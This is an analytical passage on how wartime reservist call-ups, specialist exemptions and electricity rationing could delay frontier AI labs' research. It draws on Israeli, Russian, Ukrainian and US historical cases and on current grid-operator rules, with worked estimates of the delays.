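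Rotating reservists between work and service creates problems for both employers and the army. The technology chief of a cybersecurity company told the Israel Innovation Authority that employees who had been coming and going for six months "don't really succeed in re-integrating" before the next call-up. The Jerusalem Post reports that when reservists alternate one week on base with one at home, the army uses only 38% of service days for operations, compared with 51% when they spend two-thirds of their time on base. Covering the same operations on the alternating schedule therefore takes about a third more service days.

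Reserve service may also have led some engineers to start defence companies, since they saw what soldiers lacked. Arab News credits a surge in defence innovation with helping the sector recover. But the evidence for a large increase in new founders is weak. The Israel Innovation Authority expects the number of technology companies founded in 2025 to reach 775, up from 743 in 2023, and business software remains the leading field. Other reservists have struggled to return to technology jobs, and The Jerusalem Post describes a support network that two former soldiers founded in 2024 to help them.

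Mobilisation's larger effect may come later. *Israeli reservists risk losing up to 20% of their pay* (Ganot, 2026) reports that researchers at the Taub Center, an Israeli policy institute, expect an average reservist, with at least 233 days of service, to lose nearly 5% of their salary. In 2025 the share of 26-year-old Jewish men starting a degree was 16% below its average for 2018 to 2023. Some of the men missing from that intake would have been engineers by 2029.

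### What a frontier lab would have in common with Israeli firms

American labs have customers all over the world, and Google DeepMind has a rich parent company. The largest labs also have offices abroad that could take over some work. But Israel's absentees came from thousands of firms, most of which could miss a deadline without affecting the others. Only a small number of people at a frontier lab know how to manage its largest training runs, and few outsiders could replace them quickly.

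Secret work would make it harder for engineers to split the week between the army and the lab. An engineer who spends three days a week on a classified targeting system can't answer questions about it from home on other days, and may not be allowed to use what they learned in their lab work. On the other hand, many researchers at American labs are foreign citizens, who normally can't get the security clearance that secret projects require, so they would probably stay in research.

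A Chinese lab has fewer foreign customers and overseas staff to rely on. China's mobilisation law can also require defence service from men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55, and the age limits do not apply to specialists whose skills the state needs. But the government could just as easily order the army not to take staff from a favoured lab.

### Countries that spared specialists

Russia exempted some IT specialists two days after President Vladimir Putin ordered a partial mobilisation on 21 September 2022. To qualify, they generally needed a suitable degree and a full-time job at an approved company. Even so, the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in December that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the industry's employees, had left the country that year and not returned. About 80% of them were still working for Russian companies.

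Many had left in the spring, after the invasion but before the mobilisation, so their departure is weak evidence about the exemption's effect. An exemption keeps engineers in the country only if they believe it will last, and those who left in the autumn had reason to doubt this one. It depended on the employer's paperwork, the government could withdraw it, and draft offices called up some exempt men by mistake.

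Ukraine lets employers it classes as critical temporarily exempt staff from mobilisation. Most of these employers can exempt up to half of their eligible employees, so managers have to rank their staff. A lab in that position would presumably protect the people with the rarest skills first. Ukraine also barred most men of military age from leaving the country, so its engineers had far less opportunity to emigrate than Russia's.

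Britain had learned in World War I how damaging it was to lose scientists. Henry Moseley, a physicist who had shown how to put the chemical elements in their proper order, volunteered and died at Gallipoli in 1915, aged 27. By 1939 the government had a list of reserved occupations and a register it used to direct scientists to war research. The United States deferred men in essential jobs, but it also drafted young technicians and assigned them to the Manhattan Project in an army unit called the Special Engineer Detachment.

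These policies kept scientists out of military service but rarely let them continue their peacetime research. Physicists and television engineers, for example, moved to radar. A modern government could likewise exempt every AI researcher from service, but the next model might still not get built if the government expected them to write targeting software in return.

A government can limit the economic damage of mobilisation by calling up younger people first. Israel's Finance Ministry estimates that a month of reserve duty costs the economy NIS 39,000 for a man aged 22 to 30 and NIS 75,000 for one aged 40 to 45. The estimates cover Jewish men outside the ultra-Orthodox community. In AI the difference might be smaller, because many leading researchers are in their twenties and thirties.

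### The likelier American routes

The United States has not drafted anyone since 1973, and a new draft would require an act of Congress. Existing plans start with men who turn 20 that year, and few men that age run training clusters. A company could reassign its engineers much faster. A manager could move 50 engineers from the next model to a military version of the current one in a day. The move would not change employment statistics, and nobody outside the company would know about it.

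Some engineers would volunteer, as many scientists did in World War II, but others might refuse. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, the programme behind today's Maven Smart System, and Google let the contract lapse. A war in which Americans were dying would probably change many minds, but engineers who still objected could take jobs at other labs, and their old labs would then lose researchers without the armed forces gaining any.

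Pay makes it harder for the government to recruit AI engineers. Most federal civil servants earn less than $200,000 a year, and leading labs pay senior researchers several times that. Defence companies are better placed to compete because they can offer shares and higher salaries. If military budgets rose sharply while private investment in AI collapsed, engineers could start moving from the labs to defence work without anyone ordering them to.

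Reserve commissions let executives help the armed forces without leaving their companies. In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. The Army expected about 120 hours a year from each, or 480 hours together, which is about a quarter of one full-time job. If 1,000 researchers joined on the same terms, they would add the equivalent of 60 full-time staff to the armed forces.

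So few hours can hardly slow a lab's research. The unit could matter more through its members' influence, since an executive who hears every month what commanders need may steer whole teams towards meeting those needs. The same executive could explain to commanders what the next model might do for them, which would help protect that model's training.

### Losing 150 of 1,000 researchers

Suppose a lab has 1,000 key researchers and loses 15% of them for three months. That share is about twice what Israel's technology sector lost in late 2023. If every team loses the same share and progress is proportional to staff, the lab works at 85% of its normal pace and falls behind by 0.15 × 3 months, or about two weeks. This is close to the setback estimated earlier for a lab of OpenAI's size that gave up 100,000 GPUs.

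The loss could be smaller if chips limit progress more than people do, because the remaining researchers could use the absentees' share of the GPUs. If progress depends on the square root of the number of researchers, the pace falls only to 92% of normal and the delay is about a week. If each of the 150 returning staff worked at half speed for a month while catching up, the delay would grow by about two days in the proportional case.

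Now suppose all 150 come from the team that keeps large training runs going, and nobody else can do their job. Work on the next model stops for three months, although colleagues can still run small experiments. If the lab moves 75 researchers onto the team and each is half as productive as the person they replace, the team works at a quarter of its usual pace.

| Where the 150 come from | Pace of the next model | Delay after three months |
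|---|---|---|
| All teams equally, chips the main limit | 92% | 1 week |
| All teams equally, progress proportional to staff | 85% | 2 weeks |
| One essential team, with 75 colleagues covering | 25% | 2¼ months |
| One essential team, with no cover | 0% | 3 months |

If time horizons grow at the pace METR reports, the two-week delay makes those of a lab's models about 8% shorter, and the three-month delay makes them 44% shorter. Losing the same number of people can therefore shorten time horizons more than five times as much, depending on where those people worked.

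The armed forces would probably choose engineers who can install models on new hardware and keep them running. A lab needs the same people for its training runs, so some of its teams would lose more staff than others. IATI and RISE Israel found that call-ups were also uneven between companies. In a survey of about 80 personnel managers, 16% of companies said that the army had called up more than a fifth of their staff on average. A lab should therefore negotiate a limit for each team, such as no more than one person in five, as well as a limit for the whole company.

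### AI in place of absent engineers

AI could do little to cover for absent engineers at Israeli firms in 2023, but it could do much more at a frontier lab now. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't measure how many engineers Claude could replace.

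Suppose the lab with 1,000 researchers had the same split, with AI leading 26% of the work and people leading 74%. Losing 15% of the people, spread evenly across the work, would cut the human-led part to about 63% of the original total. AI would have to lead the other 37% to keep the total unchanged. AI's share at Anthropic rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, so a rise of 11 points during a three-month absence is conceivable.

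The need to supervise AI agents could prevent this. The 850 remaining researchers would have to oversee 43% more AI-led work in total, or 68% more each. If they were already busy checking results, they would miss mistakes or leave agents waiting for approval. The agents also need GPUs, which a lab that had lost chips as well as staff would have to take from experiments or customers.

AI would probably help least if a whole team left. An AI agent can write code from a clear description, but a team that has run the same cluster for years knows things nobody has written down, such as which warnings usually mean a failing network cable. The agent might work this out from logs, but mistakes in a run on 100,000 GPUs are expensive.

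Israel provides only limited evidence of how far AI tools have replaced engineers. The number of R&D employees in its technology sector fell by about 3,500 in 2025, the first fall in a decade, while output rose. The Israel Innovation Authority thinks AI tools may explain part of the change. But hardware, where R&D employment rose, accounted for most of the growth in output, and software companies were also moving development abroad.

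AI could also reduce the armed forces' demand for engineers. If agents can connect a model to a military database and test it, a request for 150 specialists might shrink to 50. Those 50 would still have to be able to spot the agents' mistakes, and they would be the engineers the lab least wanted to lose. The lab could prepare by training a second person for every essential job and having its engineers write down how the cluster works, because a colleague brought in to help would need the same notes as an AI agent.

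## Electricity rationing and data centres in wartime

In a war, a lab could keep all its chips and engineers and still have to stop training because it had no electricity. American factories ran short of electricity soon after the country entered World War I. Emanuel, Rogers and Rickerson (2026), in *Powering the Fight*, report that demand for electricity rose by nearly 156% between 1912 and 1918. Chemical and steel plants around Niagara Falls and Buffalo had to leave machinery idle because they were about 15 megawatts short. Fifteen megawatts would run only about 14,000 of today's GPUs, but the shortage threatened supplies of chlorine for gas weapons, phosphorus for smoke bombs and alloys for rifles. The War Department later concluded that the country had enough power stations but too few lines to carry power to the factories.

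### Planning and power pools in World War II

Roosevelt ordered a survey of the power supply in March 1938, almost four years before the United States entered World War II. It found that a war would cause widespread and critical shortages. Officials expected war production to need an extra 5 gigawatts. But Charles Kellogg, who led the utilities' trade association, said in June 1940 that the power supply "need place no limitations" on making munitions. Within three weeks of Pearl Harbor, he reported that the country was 600 megawatts short.

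Linking existing power stations was the quickest remedy. In December 1941 eleven utilities in the Southwest agreed to share power for aluminium production in Arkansas. The production needed 120 megawatts, but the state had only 100. The utilities estimated that new lines between their networks would free another 200 megawatts without new power stations. The War Production Board (WPB) made such pooling compulsory nationwide in May 1942.

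US electricity demand rose 68% between 1939 and 1945, according to *Energy Infrastructure and the Defense Industrial Base*, a March 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Shortages caused some disruption but never stalled war production. The government also restricted civilian use, mostly in tolerable ways. Before the US entered the war, a shortage in the Southeast had already stopped night baseball in Atlanta, *Time* reported. Under War Production Board rules (1943), a farmer who wanted a new connection could have only 100 feet of line for each "animal unit" on the farm. For three months in 1945, shops and theatres in most of the country had to turn off their bright signs, which saved 500,000 tons of coal, according to a United Press report reposted in *America at war! (1941–)*.

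Keeping daylight saving time all year saved more. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) estimates that returning to standard time would have required about a gigawatt of new generating capacity. The WPB reported no important shortage of electricity in 1944, when cuts in aluminium production freed a lot of power. Smelters used 20,000 kilowatt-hours to make a ton of aluminium. At that rate, the electricity that the imagined cluster of 100,000 GPUs uses in a day would make about 130 tons.

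The government had less time to prepare for the Korean War. Within months of its outbreak in June 1950, power shortages stopped aluminium production in the Pacific Northwest for nearly three weeks, according to Emanuel and colleagues. Utilities had planned to expand but could not get enough copper, steel and transformers.

### How the War Production Board ranked users

In February 1942 the WPB issued an order with a detailed ranking for the area around Niagara Falls, which was short of power again (Federal Register, 1942). In a shortage, utilities had to run their plants as fully as possible and bring in power from their neighbours. If that was not enough, they cut customers' supply in three stages.

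| Stage | Who lost power | How much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customers with their own generators | Whatever the generators could replace at full output |
| 2 | Most other customers | Down to half of their peak demand in January 1942, or to 200 kilowatts if that was more |
| 3 | Named chemical and metals companies | An equal percentage each, but never below a set minimum |

The order exempted hospitals, railways, water systems, radio stations and military bases from the second stage. It also exempted plants that worked only on listed war goods, such as aircraft, guns and aluminium. Other companies could apply to the WPB for an exemption.

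Under a modern copy of this order, an AI lab would first have to start its backup generators. It would then lose half its power, because a data centre that serves the armed forces alongside millions of ordinary customers does not work exclusively on war goods. The lab would have to switch off about 50,000 GPUs in the imagined cluster unless it won an exemption or a place among the named companies.

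Under another clause, which could do more harm over time, no customer in the area could raise its peak demand by 100 kilowatts or more without permission. A hundred kilowatts is enough for about 90 GPUs, but a frontier lab expects to add hundreds of thousands each year.

### The energy needed to build weapons

Whether the government would need such an order depends first on how much energy weapons production uses. CSIS compared three production scenarios. In the baseline, production rises slightly from current rates. In the buildup, it rises enough for the armed forces to reach the size they want. In the war scenario, there is a total mobilisation for an Indo-Pacific conflict lasting about five years.

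CSIS estimated embodied energy, which is the energy needed to turn raw materials into a finished material. It multiplied the weight of each material in a weapon by the energy needed per kilogram, and then by the number of weapons built each year. The values per kilogram are 25.3 megajoules for steel, 155 for aluminium, 361 for titanium and 749 for electronics based on circuit boards. A hypothetical missile containing 200 kilograms of aluminium, 50 of steel and 20 of electronics would embody about 47,000 megajoules, almost a third of it in the electronics. Building 10,000 such missiles a year would use an average of 15 megawatts.

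The CSIS war scenario requires 17.4 petajoules of energy a year, five times the baseline. That is equivalent to 0.55 gigawatts of continuous power, about as much as one large AI site can use. The gas turbines in the xAI lawsuit can produce at least 0.495 gigawatts, and OpenAI's data centres together drew more than three times the scenario's 0.55 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The comparison overstates the weapons makers' need for electricity, because the 17.4 petajoules also include gas and coal burned directly in furnaces and other plants.

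The study describes its estimate as biased downward because it covers only some weapons, uses energy values for civilian materials, and leaves out the energy needed to assemble the weapons. But it also assumes a mobilisation on the scale of World War II, which several analysts consider very unlikely. Some experts consulted for the study said that budgets would limit production well before energy did. Even if the true figure were ten times as high, it would be 5.5 gigawatts, or less than 0.2% of the country's total energy use. The American Gas Foundation supported the study, which recommends faster permits for pipelines and power stations. The finding that the country has plenty of energy overall is more credible because it does not help the case for faster permits.

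### Why the mid-Atlantic grid could still run short

Factories need power at their own sites, and many important ones share a grid with data centres. PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 13 states in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest and for Washington, D.C. CSIS finds that PJM's region has 55% of the country's production capacity for titanium, 50% for aluminium, 31% for steel and 12% for semiconductors. Companies also plan to build 48.5 gigawatts of data centres there, equal to about 30% of the region's peak demand in the summer of 2025.

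Some of those data centres will never be built. Sofi (2026) explains in *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* that developers may propose the same project to several utilities before choosing a site. Even so, PJM (2026) expects to add up to 30 gigawatts of large computing sites by 2030, on top of the 10 gigawatts it already serves, and its interim chief executive said in early 2026 that meaningful new generating capacity was unlikely before 2032.

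Data centres also use power almost constantly, which makes it harder to maintain reliability in spring and autumn, as PJM (2026) told federal regulators in October. Power companies usually take plants and lines out of service for repairs in those seasons. In World War II, demand similarly stopped falling in summer, and utilities put off maintenance. A grid can get through one difficult year with delayed maintenance, but the risk of breakdowns grows in a long war.

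A smelter could lose its power without anyone ordering a cut, because a data centre can afford to pay much more for electricity. A GPU that rents for $3 an hour and draws 1.1 kilowatts earns about $2.70 per kilowatt-hour. At the 1944 rate of electricity use and an assumed price of $3 a kilogram, aluminium earns about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Modern smelters use less electricity, but their earnings per kilowatt-hour are still far below a GPU's. Century Aluminum idled its smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, in 2022 when power costs tripled. If a war made electricity scarce, the government might have to intervene to keep the market from allocating it to AI.

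### Who decides in a shortage

Grid operators decide how much demand must be cut, and local utilities usually decide which customers lose power. A utility switches off one group of neighbourhood circuits at a time and tries to spare circuits that serve hospitals and other essential users. States oversee most utilities and their retail service, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity markets and transmission between states.

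Military importance and the high cost of a shutdown did not guarantee electricity during the Texas winter storm of February 2021. The state's grid operator had to cut 20 gigawatts, the largest cut any North American operator had ever ordered. The National Interest's *No Grid, No Glory* (2025) reports that 12 of the 15 military installations in Texas had outages lasting several days. In Austin, the utility asked Samsung, NXP and Infineon to shut down their chip plants so that homes could keep power. According to CSIS, the companies had to scrap hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of unfinished chips and lost weeks of production.

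In July 2026, PJM proposed a plan for cutting power to large users in a shortage (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). New data centres of 50 megawatts or more would have lost power first unless they brought their own generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*.

FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on 9 October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). FERC kept two small parts (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026) and left the matter largely to the states (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026). As of December 2026, PJM therefore has no region-wide rule that new data centres lose power before homes or smelters.

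The rules may soon change again. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that several grid operators sent FERC new proposals on 16 November, some of them about flexible demand and customers who bring their own capacity. A stricter Texas law, passed in 2025, already requires users of 75 megawatts or more that connect from 2026 onwards to have equipment that lets the utility cut them off during forced outages.

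The federal government could override much of this in a war. During a war or an emergency, the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary changes in how companies generate and deliver electricity. In January 2026, when a winter storm threatened Texas, the secretary used this power to let the grid operator call on backup generators at data centres.

President Trump issued two determinations under the Defense Production Act in April 2026. Sofi reports that one found the strained grid to be a growing threat to national defence, and the other found that financial risks, slow regulation and market barriers were holding back large energy projects. Both rely on the part of the Act that lets the government pay for more production of goods such as transformers. They could make a shortage less likely in a few years, but they don't decide who gets electricity first if one happens. States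 can also restrict data centres while the federal government tries to expand the power supply. Less than three months after the determinations, New York's governor stopped new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, for a year.

### Generators at data centres

Many data centres could leave the grid for a while without shutting down. On 22 July 2026, data centres using nearly 3.9 gigawatts in PJM's region switched to their own generators after a routine fault on the grid. That is seven times the CSIS estimate of the power needed for weapons production in a major war. If owners agreed to do the same during a shortage, they could free more power than weapons makers are likely to need.

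The July switch was dangerous because it was unplanned. The sudden loss of so much demand disturbed voltage and frequency across the eastern United States. PJM has asked FERC to require large computing sites, starting in January 2027, to stay connected through brief faults. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, made its own proposal in November.

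Fuel limits how long a data centre can run on backup generators. A large diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so the imagined cluster would need about 185,000 gallons a day, or some 20 tanker lorries. The armed forces would also need diesel, and the US military requires its bases to have at least 14 days of backup power for critical missions. Owners installed most of these generators for emergencies lasting hours or days, so they are better suited to a heatwave than to a five-year war.

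Gas turbines that run all the time are more useful, because a site that has its own does not depend on the utility's list of circuits, but the site still needs gas from pipelines. In December 2022 a winter storm froze gas wells and lowered pipeline pressure, and PJM had to use emergency procedures. In March 2026 the large technology companies promised the White House that they would build, bring or buy the power they need. New turbines take six to seven years to arrive, according to CSIS, so a lab that had not ordered them before a war would probably not get them in time.

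### Ukraine's rationing

Ukraine has rationed electricity for much of the time since autumn 2022 as Russia has attacked its grid. Emanuel and colleagues cite Ukrainian officials' count of more than 1,000 such attacks since the full-scale invasion in February 2022. The grid operator, Ukrenergo, limits how much electricity each region may use, and local utilities divide customers into groups that lose power in turn, sometimes for most of the day. Hospitals, water systems and arms makers normally keep their supply, and the government has also spared companies that import enough of their own electricity.

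Too many exemptions made the outages worse for everyone else, and in late 2025 the government told officials to review the list of protected users. Suppose a grid can supply 90 gigawatts but demand is 100, and 40 gigawatts of that demand is protected. The other customers lose power for an average of four hours a day. Moving 20 gigawatts of data centres onto the protected list raises that average to six hours. If those data centres instead halve their use, no other customer loses power.

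Ukraine has no frontier AI lab, so its rationing shows only how a government treats ordinary electricity users. Its experience also shows that computing can be moved more easily than most industries. Shortly before the invasion, Ukraine changed its law to let ministries keep data abroad, and it then moved many important records to foreign cloud servers. An American lab could likewise shift customers' requests from Virginia to Oregon within minutes if it had spare chips there, whereas a titanium plant would have to wait for its power to return.

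### Cutting data centres or protecting them

Data centres are an obvious choice for the first power cuts. Each one uses as much power as a small city, many have generators, and voters would rather lose AI services than heating. CSIS assumes that data centres can do little to reduce their demand during a shortage. This assumption is reasonable for data centres that serve customers around the clock, but much less so for those that train models, because a lab can save a training run and stop it within minutes.

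Short power cuts would hardly slow research, even though training would probably be the first work to stop. If a lab lost all its power for four hours on 25 evenings in a year, it would lose 100 hours, or just over 1% of its computing time. For a lab whose compute quadruples every year, that would be a setback of about three days.

A freeze like the one in the Niagara order would do far more damage. If no data centre could draw more power than before, a lab could add compute only by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. Suppose new chips do 40% more calculation per watt each year. After a year the lab would have 1.4 times its original compute instead of four times, which would put it about nine months behind. This would not look like diversion, because the government would have taken no GPUs for military use. But if the power went to arms factories, the effect on the next models would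 be much the same.

Data centres that already do military work are the most likely to be protected from rationing. In 2015 Congress created a category for power equipment that serves critical defence facilities, which officials have so far used almost entirely for military bases. CSIS wants to extend it to smelters and chip plants, and a data centre that runs models on classified networks would have at least as good a claim as they do. The protection would cover the lines and substations that supply the building, so a lab would have a reason to house a few hundred military GPUs with its training cluster. Officials could reply that the military GPUs need less than a megawatt and that the rest of the building can shut down when the grid runs short.
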